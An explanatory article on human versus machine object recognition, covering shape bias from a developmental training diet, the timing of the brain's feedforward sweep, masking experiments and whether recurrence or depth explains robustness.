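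### Starting with blurred vision

A newborn sees a blurred world with little contrast and weak colours, while a network gets sharp, colourful photographs from the first day of training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues tested whether this difference helps to explain why networks prefer texture. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and used them to alter a classifier's training images. They call the result a developmental visual diet. As the simulated child grows up, three things change:

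- Blur decreases. For an image 224 pixels wide, eyesight about as poor as a newborn's corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and normal adult eyesight to 0.3 pixels.
- Contrast sensitivity improves. The software splits the image into coarse and fine wave patterns and deletes those that are too weak to see at that age.
- Colour becomes stronger. Each image is a mixture of its grey and colour versions, and the share of colour grows from 0 to 100 percent.

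The test images were always sharp and in full colour. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. With the new training, it reached 0.90, which is roughly within the human range.

Accuracy depends on how long the network trains with simulated poor eyesight. In the version with a shape bias of 0.90, the simulated age rose by one month with each pass through the training images. At two months per pass, shape bias was 0.83 and accuracy was 4.3 points below the ordinary network's 63.0 percent. At four months per pass, shape bias was 0.70 and accuracy was 65.0 percent, higher than the ordinary network's. Lu, Thorat and colleagues describe a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy, so the one-month version presumably lost more than 4.3 points.

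To test whether seeing enough degraded images would teach any network to use shape, the researchers gave another network the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. After the first 20 months of simulated development, its shape bias stayed clearly below that of the network with the natural order, so the order itself made a difference.

Of the three changes, contrast had the largest effect on shape bias. Training with the contrast change alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for all three together. Strong, coarse patterns mostly carry an object's overall form, and many of the weak ones carry its texture, so removing the weak ones early on leaves the network with little except form to learn from.

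### Is it really using shape?

A network's shape bias can rise just because it uses texture less, so these figures alone don't show that it recognizes shapes better. A second test provides stronger evidence, using 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as the buildings of a village, together form a hidden shape, such as a cat. The score is the percentage of hidden shapes that the network identifies, so using texture less isn't enough to raise it.

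The ordinary ResNet-50 named 8.7 percent of the hidden shapes, a network with stylised training named 14.3 percent, and one trained with the developmental diet named 36.2 percent. The diet improved shape recognition, but the network still missed almost two thirds of the shapes.

The researchers also report that it beat large VLMs, including GPT-4o at 15.2 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21.2 percent. This comparison is less convincing because they describe instructing the VLMs to act as an ImageNet classifier and pick one of 1,000 labels, without mentioning a hidden shape. Given that instruction, "village" is a sensible answer to a picture of a village.

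The diet also made the classifier more resistant to attacks. Under a many-step attack, its accuracy was 39 percent, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary network. But the attack could change each pixel value by only a thousandth of its range, about a quarter of a brightness level. Li and colleagues attacked detectors with changes of up to 4 or 8 levels, so this result provides little evidence about whether the diet would protect a detector.

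### Training or architecture?

The ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 0.90 has the same layers as the one with 0.34, and both process each image once. Lu, Thorat and colleagues also found large increases in shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers. A network's preference for texture therefore depends heavily on which images it sees during training and in what order, and is not an unavoidable result of processing an image layer by layer.

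Other studies suggest the same. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that a gradual progression of training images led to more global, shape-based processing. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* applies a similar schedule to networks that learn from unlabeled videos. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* describes one-pass networks that join separate pieces of a line into a contour much as people do, but only after extra training on that task.

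A BagNet's architecture prevents it from solving visual anagrams reliably, however it is trained, because its units never receive information from two distant pieces at once. A network needs both a way to relate distant parts, through large receptive fields or attention, and training that rewards it for doing so. The supervised ViT-B/16 could relate distant parts through attention, but its training apparently didn't reward this enough.

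It is unclear whether detectors would benefit, because Lu, Thorat and colleagues tested only classification. A detector also has to find small objects and place their boxes precisely, which depends on fine detail, and months of simulated blur might make this harder. But the fastest version of the diet doubled shape bias with no loss of accuracy, and a developer could use such a network as a backbone without changing the rest of the detector.

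## How do people recognise objects in a fraction of a second?

The brain has layers, as detectors do, and the fastest part of human vision seems to run through them in much the same order, from small, simple patterns to large, complex ones. This similarity counts against the one-pass explanation, in which detectors process an image layer by layer while people grasp a scene as a whole.

### From the eye to the temporal lobe

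The retina turns light into electrical signals, which pass through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. From there, the signals that matter most for recognising objects go through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), on the lower side of the brain. Neuroscientists call this route the ventral stream. A separate route towards the top of the head deals more with where things are and how to reach for them.

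*Evaluating Integration Strategies for Visuo-Haptic Object Recognition* describes how receptive fields grow and neurons respond to increasingly complex features along the ventral stream. A V1 neuron may respond to an edge at one angle in a tiny part of the view, while an IT neuron may respond to a face almost anywhere near the centre.

*How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes object recognition as untangling. When a car turns or moves closer, it produces a different pattern of activity in the retina. The patterns for cars and faces are so mixed up there that no simple rule can separate them. In the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a weighted sum of the neurons' activity is enough to tell them apart. The ventral stream adds no information to what the eye supplied, but, like the backbone of an object detector, it rearranges that information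 so that the answer is easy to read out.

The first wave of activity to pass up the ventral stream is called the feedforward sweep. According to *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, feedback connections in this stream are about as dense as feedforward ones. We therefore can't infer from the wiring how much recognition depends on the first sweep, but timing gives some clues.

### A brain signal after 150 milliseconds

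Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed participants photographs they had never seen before for 20 milliseconds each. Participants had to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2000) report in *Fast processing of natural scenes* that people are usually right about 94 percent of the time in this task and take 400 to 450 milliseconds to respond.

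Those reaction times include the time it takes to move a finger. To measure the visual part alone, Thorpe and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. About 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the signals at the front of the head began to differ between photographs with and without animals. By then, the brain must have processed the picture enough to tell whether it contained an animal.

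The 150 milliseconds limit the possible explanations more than the 20-millisecond flash does, because the brain keeps working on a picture after it has gone. VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, counts up to ten stages between the retina and the higher temporal cortex, and inferotemporal (IT) neurons start responding after about 100 milliseconds. That leaves roughly 10 milliseconds per stage. A signal that passed through every stage, returned to the start and passed through them all again would need about 300 milliseconds, so the timing rules out a complete second pass. It doesn't rule out every kind of feedback, because a short loop between neighbouring areas might take only 20 to 40 milliseconds.

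At this speed, most neurons have time to fire only once before the next stage has to respond. VanRullen and colleagues tested whether that could be enough by simulating a network in which each neuron fired at most once. Strongly stimulated neurons fire first, so the order of firing carries information even when the number of spikes doesn't. The network's four layers detected contrasts, then edges, then eyes and mouths, and finally faces. It found faces in ordinary photographs about as well as the best software of the late 1990s, although the researchers had set its connections by hand for that one task.

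VanRullen and Thorpe tested whether the 150-millisecond signal could reflect simple differences between photographs of animals and other photographs, such as colour and texture. They had 16 people look for animals in some blocks of trials and for vehicles in others, so the same animal photographs were targets in one block and non-targets in the next. The signals for targets and non-targets still diverged at about 150 milliseconds, so they depended on what the person was looking for.

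Johnson and Olshausen (2003) gave another reason to doubt that the early signal marks the moment of recognition. It starts at the same time whether the person answers quickly or slowly. They linked recognition to a later signal, between 150 and 300 milliseconds, whose timing varies with reaction time. The later end of that range would leave time for feedback. Eye movements, however, suggest faster recognition. When two scenes appear side by side, people can start looking towards the one with an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds. VanRullen allows 20 milliseconds for starting the eye movement, which puts the decision at about 100 milliseconds.

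Practice doesn't seem to shorten the process. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on one set of photographs for three weeks. The participants sorted new photographs just as fast as the familiar ones.

### What a mask interrupts

Recurrence in the brain includes connections within one area as well as feedback to earlier areas. Researchers can't simply switch it off in a volunteer, so they disrupt it with backward masking, in which a mask replaces the picture, as in the tests of how much people use an object's surroundings. The picture's first sweep of signals stays ahead of the mask's signals, so the mask doesn't disrupt it. But when feedback from the picture returns to V1, the neurons there are already responding to the mask.

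VanRullen and Koch asked participants to respond to a P and ignore a B or an R. In some trials, the P appeared for 26 milliseconds, then one of the other letters replaced it for 26 milliseconds. Participants almost always saw only the second letter, yet their fastest responses were the same as if the P had appeared alone. The responses stayed the same for about 25 milliseconds after people began to respond correctly, which matches the P's head start over the second letter. Responses took more than another 100 milliseconds to agree fully with what people had consciously seen. VanRullen concludes that the first sweep can trigger a correct action, but that seeing something consciously requires feedback.

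In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) used masks to find out what recurrence adds. They showed people 24 pictures of objects, followed by a mask after either 17 or 600 milliseconds, and trained software to work out from brain activity which object the person was looking at. For the first 100 milliseconds or so, the delay made little difference. After that, the software did better with the late mask. From about 120 milliseconds, software trained on trials with one delay also did much worse on trials with the other, so the early mask had changed the pattern of activity and not just weakened it.

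In brain scans, activity in a high-level object area most resembled a middle layer of AlexNet with the early mask and the last layer with the late mask. Recurrence therefore seems to produce more complex features from the same picture. But even with the early mask, people chose the correct one of two answers about 79 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent with the late mask, so they still had most of the information they needed for this easy task.

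Masking doesn't show whether the lost activity came from feedback or from connections within an area, however, and a mask might simply make the picture's signal harder to detect. Xie, Singer and colleagues argue against this last explanation because their software could still identify objects fairly well within the early-mask trials. A mask also doesn't necessarily stop all recurrence. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) combined masks with a strict time limit and estimated that this still left up to 200 milliseconds for recurrence. The first sweep probably does much of the processing needed to recognise a masked picture, but recurrence may also contribute.

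Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018) found a similar division using a different method. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, they showed pictures in very fast streams. As the streams got faster, the first wave of brain activity ended earlier, while information about the object's category peaked later. They take the delay as a sign of slow, recurrent processing.

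### Seeing the large letter first

Vision scientists call perception holistic when it depends on how the parts fit together as well as on the parts themselves. Many think that people notice the overall form before the details, an effect called global precedence.

The classic evidence comes from David Navon, who in 1977 showed people large letters made of small ones, such as a big H built out of little S's. People named the large letter faster than the small ones. When the letters differed, the large letter slowed people down in naming the small ones, but the small letters did not slow them down in naming the large one. In later experiments, the large letter's speed advantage disappeared or reversed when the large letter took up much of the view.

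People also grasp the gist of a scene very quickly. They can recognise pictures in a stream that shows more than ten a second, and participants in a study by Biederman and colleagues noticed the surroundings of a misplaced hydrant in a single 150-millisecond glimpse. People can do this even without paying close attention. In experiments VanRullen describes, people who had to concentrate on letters in the middle of the screen could still tell whether a photograph that appeared off to the side contained an animal.

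*View from the top* (Hochstein and Ahissar, 2002) proposes reverse hierarchy theory as an explanation. The first sweep of signals passes up through the visual areas without the person being aware of it. Conscious perception starts at the top, where neurons with large receptive fields signal something general, such as "a forest". Feedback then travels to the lower areas, where neurons with small receptive fields represent the details of individual trees.

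The theory also explains why some searches are easy. People notice a red dot among green ones right away, which Hochstein and Ahissar attribute to high-level neurons that cover much of the scene. People take longer to find a red circle among red squares and green circles because they have to use the lower areas and attend to one place after another.

Reverse hierarchy theory still requires the brain to process images in layers, because a signal must reach the top layer before a general impression can form there. People may see a forest before its trees because their first conscious impression comes from the last layer, even though earlier layers have already responded to the trees.

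Artificial networks show that the two ideas are compatible. DINOv2 and SigLIP did well on visual anagrams in a single pass. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* describes a test in which 12 of 256 short line segments form a path, while most of the others point in random directions. AlexNet learned to detect the path, although it has neither attention nor recurrence to connect distant segments directly.

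Some researchers think the layered account leaves out something basic. *Hierarchical Object Representations in the Visual Cortex and Computer Vision* summarises an argument by Herzog and Clarke from studies of crowding, in which nearby objects make a shape at the edge of vision hard to identify. Adding more objects sometimes makes the shape easier to see, if the extra objects form a group of their own. A model that mixes everything within a receptive field would predict the opposite. Herzog and Clarke conclude that vision works globally and in repeated steps. Their argument is against a purely local, one-way process, so it leaves room for layers that send signals in both directions.

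### The right colour on the wrong shape

People can also make mistakes at first glance that look rather like feature interference. In 1982, Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. People had to report the digits first, which drew their attention away from the letters. They then often combined the colour of one letter with the shape of another. For example, someone shown a blue X and a red T might report a red X.

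Treisman and Schmidt called these errors illusory conjunctions. They occurred in roughly a third of trials, much more often than reports of colours or letters that weren't there, so random guessing can't easily explain them. People had to name the digits before the letters, so faulty memory could explain the errors, but they also appeared when people only had to say whether two items matched. Researchers have since argued about how many of the errors come from guessing and memory.

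Treisman's explanation, feature integration theory, is that the brain registers colours and shapes separately and needs attention to join them. Tsotsos's example of the red and blue shapes relies on the same effect. The Vision Sciences Society's *Feedforward & Recurrent Streams in Visual Perception* points out that reverse hierarchy theory reverses Treisman's order, putting the general impression first and the separate features later.

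People can find an animal in a cluttered photograph at a glimpse, even though they can't reliably match a colour to a letter that quickly. VanRullen argues that this is because the brain has neurons tuned to familiar things such as animals and faces, but none for arbitrary combinations of features. In the experiments with letters in the middle of the screen, people easily detected an animal off to the side but struggled to tell a red-green disc from a green-red one.

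Even familiar things interfere with each other when they are close together. VanRullen and colleagues showed people two pictures at once, followed by a mask, and asked whether both belonged to the same category, such as animal or non-animal. They set the timing so that each person could categorise a single picture correctly 85 percent of the time. If people handled both pictures as well as one, they would answer correctly whenever they got both right or both wrong:

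0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, or about 75 percent

People scored 70 to 75 percent when the pictures were 8 degrees apart, a little less than the width of a fist at arm's length. They scored only 60 to 65 percent when the pictures were 3 degrees apart, and guessing would give 50 percent. VanRullen thinks pictures this close together fall within the receptive fields of the same high-level neurons and compete, and that attention has to settle the competition. The first sweep in people therefore seems to have a problem similar to the one that large receptive fields create in detectors.

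### What preschoolers recognise in a tenth of a second

If people needed decades of visual experience to recognise objects robustly, young children should do badly on difficult pictures. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, tested 128 children aged 3 to 5 on outline drawings that were complete, distorted or missing pieces. Each drawing appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a mask before and after it, and the child chose between two possible objects.

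The 4- and 5-year-olds did better than chance with every kind of outline, even at 100 milliseconds. The 3-year-olds did so with complete outlines, but beat chance with distorted or incomplete ones only at certain longer exposures. The full study, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), reports that children succeed at 100 milliseconds from the age of 3, even under these difficult conditions. Beating chance with only two options is a modest standard, and the children didn't have to name the objects themselves.

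Neural networks did even worse on this task. The researchers took each network's features, trained a simple classifier on photographs of the two objects, and tested it on the drawings. They tried six types of classifier and up to 300 photographs, then kept the best result, which favoured the networks. In the 2024 version, the networks rarely matched the older children, and mostly matched the youngest only at the shortest exposures or with missing outlines. Networks with recurrence generally did better than similar ones without it, and so did networks trained on repainted pictures. According to the 2025 study, the only models that matched the children had been trained on more examples of objects than a child could ever see.

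Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, estimated in more detail how much children see. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, some of them on increasingly distorted photographs. In one version, they turned up to 35 percent of the pixels black or white. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the child pointed to one of 16 icons.

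The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, made more mistakes than adults even on undistorted pictures, largely because they did badly on certain objects. They recognised 36 percent of undistorted clocks, for instance, while adults recognised 97 percent. But noise reduced their accuracy by about the same proportion as it did for adults. They were also more accurate on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, and relied on shape as strongly as adults did.

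To compare a person's visual experience with a network's, we have to decide what counts as one image. A 5-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 79 million seconds in total. At about 2.6 glances per second, that makes roughly 200 million images. If only one image a minute is new, the total is 1.3 million.

Huber and colleagues estimated in several ways how many images people have seen by a given age. The most robust network in their comparison was about as accurate on distorted pictures as 13- to 15-year-olds, but it had processed 7.2 billion images in training. That is roughly nine times the most generous estimate for those teenagers, about 779 million glances. A smaller network was about as robust as a 6- or 7-year-old after training on 14 million different pictures, which is close to what such a child would have seen at one new image every eight seconds.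 However, the network went through its pictures many times.

These numbers can't show why children need less. A child sees continuous movement, looks at the same toy from many sides and chooses where to look next, while a network trains on unrelated photographs. Children may also start with an advantage, since *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports that brain activity already differs between categories of objects at two months. Their vision is still developing at 5. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* notes that children don't recognise objects in clutter, noise or unusual lighting as well as adults do until at least age 10.

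### Why being fast doesn't explain being robust

The speed of human vision is a problem for the one-pass explanation. If the fastest part of seeing is a largely one-way pass through layers, then people and detectors are fast for the same reason, and speed can't explain why people cope with pictures that defeat detectors. People's robustness could come from a better first pass, from the recurrent processing that follows, or from both.

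Klein and colleagues tested whether the first sweep resembles a neural network, with people and networks differing only because people go on thinking about the picture. If so, people should make more network-like mistakes when they have less time. The researchers showed people pictures of eight kinds of object for between 8 and 267 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and compared their mistakes with those of ten networks. They blurred many of the pictures or added noise because the networks made almost no mistakes on clear ones.

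Their measure, error consistency, compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two observers are each right 80 percent of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of pictures. If they actually agree on 84 percent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

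People who saw an image for 17 milliseconds were right 40 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Their mistakes became more like the networks' as viewing time increased, and then the similarity levelled off. From 17 milliseconds onwards, people agreed with each other more than with the networks. Klein and colleagues conclude that human and machine vision differ from an early stage, and that slow, high-level reasoning can't account for the gap.

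The shortest exposures are a weak test of this, because κ also depends on accuracy. If a person is right 40 percent of the time and a network 85 percent, they can agree on at most 55 percent of pictures, and κ can't exceed about 0.21 however similar their vision is. Longer exposures make the comparison fairer, because people's accuracy catches up with the networks', but they also leave more time for recurrence.

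## Does taking a second look explain human robustness?

The brain keeps working on a picture after the first sweep of signals, and most detectors don't. Tsotsos, who co-wrote the elephant study, thinks this difference explains many of the detectors' failures. Experiments on monkeys and people suggest that extra processing helps with difficult pictures. But a network can get much of the same benefit from more layers, without sending signals back to earlier ones.

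### How selective tuning works

In a layered network, the signals from an object spread out as they move up, because each unit passes its output to several units in the next layer. The signals from two nearby objects can therefore meet in the same units. In *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited*, Tsotsos calls this crosstalk. It is essentially what Rosenfeld and colleagues call feature interference in detectors. Tsotsos's theory, selective tuning, describes how the brain could separate the signals again:

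1. If the person knows what to look for, signals from the top prepare the lower layers, for example by weakening responses to places where the object is unlikely to be.
2. Signals from the picture pass up through the layers once. For a simple task with a clearly visible object, this is enough.
3. For a harder task, the units in the top layer compete, and those with the strongest responses win.
4. The competition moves down. In each layer, the inputs to the winning units compete with each other, and the brain blocks the connections from the losers.
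5. Signals pass up again through the connections that remain, with less interference from the surroundings. The cycle can then repeat.

In *Attentional Modulation and Selection* (Rothenstein and Tsotsos, 2014), several units can win the competition together if their responses are close enough. If the allowed difference is 1, for example, units with responses of 9.0 and 8.6 both win, and a unit with a response of 6.0 loses. The process blocks signals but never strengthens them. At the end, a winning unit responds as it would if its object were on an empty background.

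The theory predicts that people perceive things poorly just around the object they are attending to, but perceive things farther away normally. *The Attentional Suppressive Surround* reports substantial experimental support for this prediction. That is evidence for the blocking in step 4, but not for the idea that blocking corrects a mistaken first impression.

### Would it turn the zebra back into a cat?

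YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra until Rosenfeld and colleagues blanked the pixels around the cat. Selective tuning would have to find those pixels by working backwards from "zebra", so the result depends on which pixels produced that label.

Suppose the first pass gives "zebra" a score of 9 and "cat" a score of 8, and the cat's own pixels contribute 7 of the 8 points for "cat". If they also contribute 5 of the 9 points for "zebra", the surroundings contribute only 4, so the network blocks the surroundings and "cat" wins the second pass by 7 to 5. But if the surroundings contribute 6 of the 9 points for "zebra", the network blocks the cat instead, and "zebra" wins by 6 to 1, a more confident mistake than before.

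Tsotsos allows for a wrong first choice by letting the process move on to the next candidate, but something still has to detect the error. As Quanta Magazine points out, a network that can take a second look also needs a way to determine when to take one. A person looking for a cat would have an advantage, because step 1 could favour cat-like signals from the start.

*STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) built selective tuning into a convolutional network. The network located objects in ImageNet photographs without being trained on bounding boxes, and the paper reported better results than the leading methods of the time. This shows that a backward signal can find the pixels that led to an answer. Correcting a wrong answer is harder, because the pixels that led to it may belong to something other than the object.

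### An answer that arrives 30 milliseconds late

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, looked for signs of extra processing in monkeys. They collected hundreds of "challenge" pictures that the monkeys recognised but one-pass networks did not, along with control pictures on which the monkeys did equally well. They then recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and measured when their activity was enough to identify the object.

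For the challenge pictures, this took about 30 milliseconds longer. The monkeys were equally accurate on both sets, so the delay doesn't just mean that they found some pictures harder to recognise. The networks' features predicted about 50 percent of the variation in the neurons' earliest responses, but less than 20 percent between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when the answers to many of the challenge pictures emerged.

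A delay of 30 milliseconds is probably too short for a complete second pass, but it leaves time for shorter loops. According to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, feedback can affect the area directly below in the visual hierarchy in as little as 10 milliseconds. Kar and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence for recurrence in general than for the full trip down and up that selective tuning describes.

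### When something blocks the view

Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, found a similar delay in people. They showed 15 people objects, some partly covered, for 34 milliseconds each and measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They then used software to try to identify the object from these measurements.

| | Nothing covered | 60 percent covered |
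|---|---|---|
| Software starts to beat chance | 79 ms | 123 ms |
| Software is most accurate | 139 ms | 199 ms |
| Effect of a mask after the picture | No significant effect | Software no longer beats chance |

The participants' answers followed the same pattern. The mask made them less accurate only when the object was partly covered. Masking mainly disrupts recurrence, so this suggests that people need recurrence mainly when part of an object is hidden.

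A weaker brain signal could also make the software succeed later. To test this, Rajaei and colleagues trained the software on brain activity for uncovered objects and tested it on activity for covered ones. The activity for covered objects tended to match earlier activity for uncovered objects, as it would if the same processing happened later. The activity also stayed in roughly the same part of the brain from 110 to 200 milliseconds, so the researchers think most of the recurrence was local. They don't rule out long-distance feedback for more complicated pictures, such as objects on natural backgrounds.

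Recurrence might help by "explaining away" what is missing. Suppose a picture shows a garment with no long sleeves visible. If nothing is in front of it, it is probably a T-shirt. But if a bag covers the places where the sleeves would be, not seeing them is no longer evidence against a pullover. An observer who recognises the bag first can use it to interpret the garment.

*Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (Kang, Midler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 kinds of network. In each picture, one item (a T-shirt, pullover, bag or boot) hid 50 to 75 percent of another. Almost all the recurrent networks were better at naming the hidden item when they had to name the front item one step earlier. One-pass networks, which named both at once, did slightly worse on the hidden item than when they named it alone.

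After a recurrent network's first step, the researchers then replaced its internal signals with those from a picture that had the same hidden item but a different front item. The network made more mistakes about the hidden item, so it had been using information it had already computed about the front one.

But explaining away didn't require a loop. Kang and colleagues also built one-pass networks that identified the front item at a middle layer and the hidden item at a later one. These were better at identifying the hidden item than similar networks that identified the items in the opposite order. The order of the two answers seems to matter more than whether the signal loops between them.

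The researchers also tested people online. Each participant saw a single item, then a picture in which one item partly hid another. When the single item was the one in front, participants named the hidden item correctly 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent when it was a random item, and answered about 40 milliseconds faster. This fits explaining away, but the participants had seen the front item in advance, so the test doesn't show that people identify and use it within one glance. Only 41 of the 182 participants passed the quality checks.

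### A stretcher seen for 40 milliseconds

People take longer to name an object the further it is turned from upright, while one-pass networks take the same time on every picture. Abbas and Deny point out this difference in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), and suggest that people use recurrence to recognise turned objects.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested how well people recognize objects without the extra time. They made pictures of 51 three-dimensional computer models, upright and turned, without backgrounds. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Participants then chose between two names, so guessing would give 50 percent. Everyone later repeated the test without a time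 limit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

When people saw the turned objects for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the classifiers did. At 150 milliseconds they did almost 19 points better. That is still too short for the eyes to move to a new spot, so the improvement must come from what the brain does with a single glance. One explanation is recurrence, and another is that a longer exposure lets the brain collect more information before the mask appears.

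Without a time limit, people gained about another 10 points. They took two seconds on average, enough for about five glances, so eye movements may have contributed. They could also see the two names along with the picture and had seen the same pictures before.

People and classifiers scored so close together partly because of how the researchers chose the pictures. Nearly half of the turned objects were in poses that another network, EfficientNet, had gotten wrong. The five classifiers were right 54 percent of the time on those and 80 percent of the time on the rest, while people did about equally well on both. Without the poses EfficientNet got wrong, the classifiers would have outscored people at 40 milliseconds by about ten points.

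People and classifiers also made different mistakes. All the classifiers labelled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right even at 40 milliseconds. People had trouble with a jellyfish, which has the same general shape and colour as a lampshade, but the classifiers recognised it. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people in a hurry still rely on overall structure, while the classifiers rely on details. Taking away the second look lowers people's scores but doesn't make them see like a one-pass network.

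Gemini 1.5 Flash almost matched people who had no time limit. VLMs normally encode an image only once, so Gemini's score suggests that a second look may not be necessary for this task. But it's unclear why Gemini did so much better than the other models. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have compared the two names with the picture, or that its training data may have been different.

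### Why a loop can become a stack of layers

A recurrent layer combines its input with its own previous output:

hₜ = f(W·x + U·hₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input from the image, hₜ is the layer's output at step t, W and U are weights, and f sets negative values to zero. Suppose W·x is 2, U is 0.5 and the output starts at zero. The first three steps then give:

2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5

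A network with three layers and no loops can produce the same outputs, 2, 3 and 3.5, if each layer receives the image and the output of the layer before it, and all three use the same W and U. Researchers call this unrolling the loop. Unrolling also works for feedback to earlier layers. Researchers make one copy of the whole network for each step and connect the later layers of one copy to the earlier layers of the next, so that every connection runs forwards.

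A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is the same as a deeper one-pass network in which some layers share their weights. An ordinary deep network has more freedom, because each layer can have its own weights. Kang and colleagues found that their deepest one-pass network did slightly better with separate weights than with shared ones. It also beat most of the recurrent networks and nearly matched the best, which ran for ten steps.

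In their tests, accuracy depended mainly on how many times a network transformed its input, whether through added layers or repeated steps. The benefit levelled off after about eight transformations. Rajaei and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their recurrent network, unlike AlexNet, matched people on covered objects, but they note that it was equivalent to a very deep network without loops. Kar and colleagues likewise found that both very deep networks and shallower recurrent ones better predicted the late responses of monkeys' neurons.

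Loops still have advantages. They let the brain reuse the same neurons instead of needing new ones for each step. The brain can also take more steps on a difficult picture than on an easy one, while an ordinary deep network always runs all its layers. These are good reasons for a brain to use loops, but they don't mean that a detector needs loops to be robust.

### Fifteen networks and 218 people

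Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested whether recurrence helps networks recognise the pictures for which people seem to need it. They altered pictures of eight kinds of object in 16 ways, for example by covering the object with black discs, deleting parts of it or putting clutter behind it. The 218 participants saw each picture for 50 milliseconds. A mask reduced their accuracy on the harder alterations but had no significant effect on the easier ones. It also reduced accuracy most where people took longest to answer (a correlation of 0.92). Both results suggest that people used recurrence on the hard pictures.

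The researchers gave the same task to nine recurrent and six one-pass networks. Larger networks did better, with a correlation between accuracy and the number of weights of 0.69, rising to 0.75 on the hard pictures. Once they took size into account, recurrence had no significant effect on accuracy. The most accurate network was VGG16, a one-pass design from 2014 with far more weights than most of the others.

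With only 15 networks, this analysis could easily miss a modest benefit of recurrence. The two studies' results also differ on what matters instead, since Kang and colleagues found that accuracy depended on depth and hardly on the number of weights. VGG16 has many weights and many layers, so its success doesn't show which matters. But neither study found that recurrence gives a special advantage on difficult pictures.

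Maniquet and colleagues also compared which objects people and networks mixed up. The larger a recurrent network was, the less its confusions resembled people's, while the one-pass networks showed no such trend. So the loops in these networks may work quite differently from those in the brain. The study counts against recurrence as engineers have built it so far, but people may still rely on recurrence.

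### Networks with feedback built in

In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Spoerer and colleagues compared networks with different kinds of connection. Some had connections within a layer, some had connections back to an earlier layer, and some had both. These recurrent networks were better at recognising partly hidden digits, but the images were simple and artificial.

In *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021) used more varied images of partly hidden objects, from handwritten digits to household items. Their recurrent networks beat one-pass networks with similar numbers of weights, and sometimes corrected a wrong first guess at a later step. However, all of these networks were tiny. The recurrent ones had only two hidden layers and ran for four steps, so they were much shallower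 than a modern backbone even if each step is counted as a separate set of layers.

In *Deep Feedback Models*, Calhas and Oliveira (2025) added feedback to a larger network, ResNet-18. The network runs five times on each image, and each time it receives the image and a summary of its own previous output. A fading factor makes each correction smaller than the last, so the output settles. The researchers trained the network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels, with different amounts of random noise.

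| | With feedback | Without feedback | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 41.8 | 36.3 | 5.5 |
| Most noise | 27.8 | 26.0 | 1.8 |

The feedback network was more accurate than the ordinary network at every noise level, so Calhas and Oliveira describe it as more robust. But it lost more accuracy as the noise increased, 14.0 points compared with 10.3, and kept 66 percent of its original accuracy, compared with 72 percent for the ordinary network. Feedback made the network better at recognising images in general, but didn't make it less sensitive to noise. Some of the gain may come from running the network five times, which is like using a network with five times as many layers.

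Feedback to earlier layers can also make networks hard to train. Kang and colleagues tried many arrangements, and a lot of them performed poorly. They kept only the four that could compete with networks whose loops stayed within a layer.

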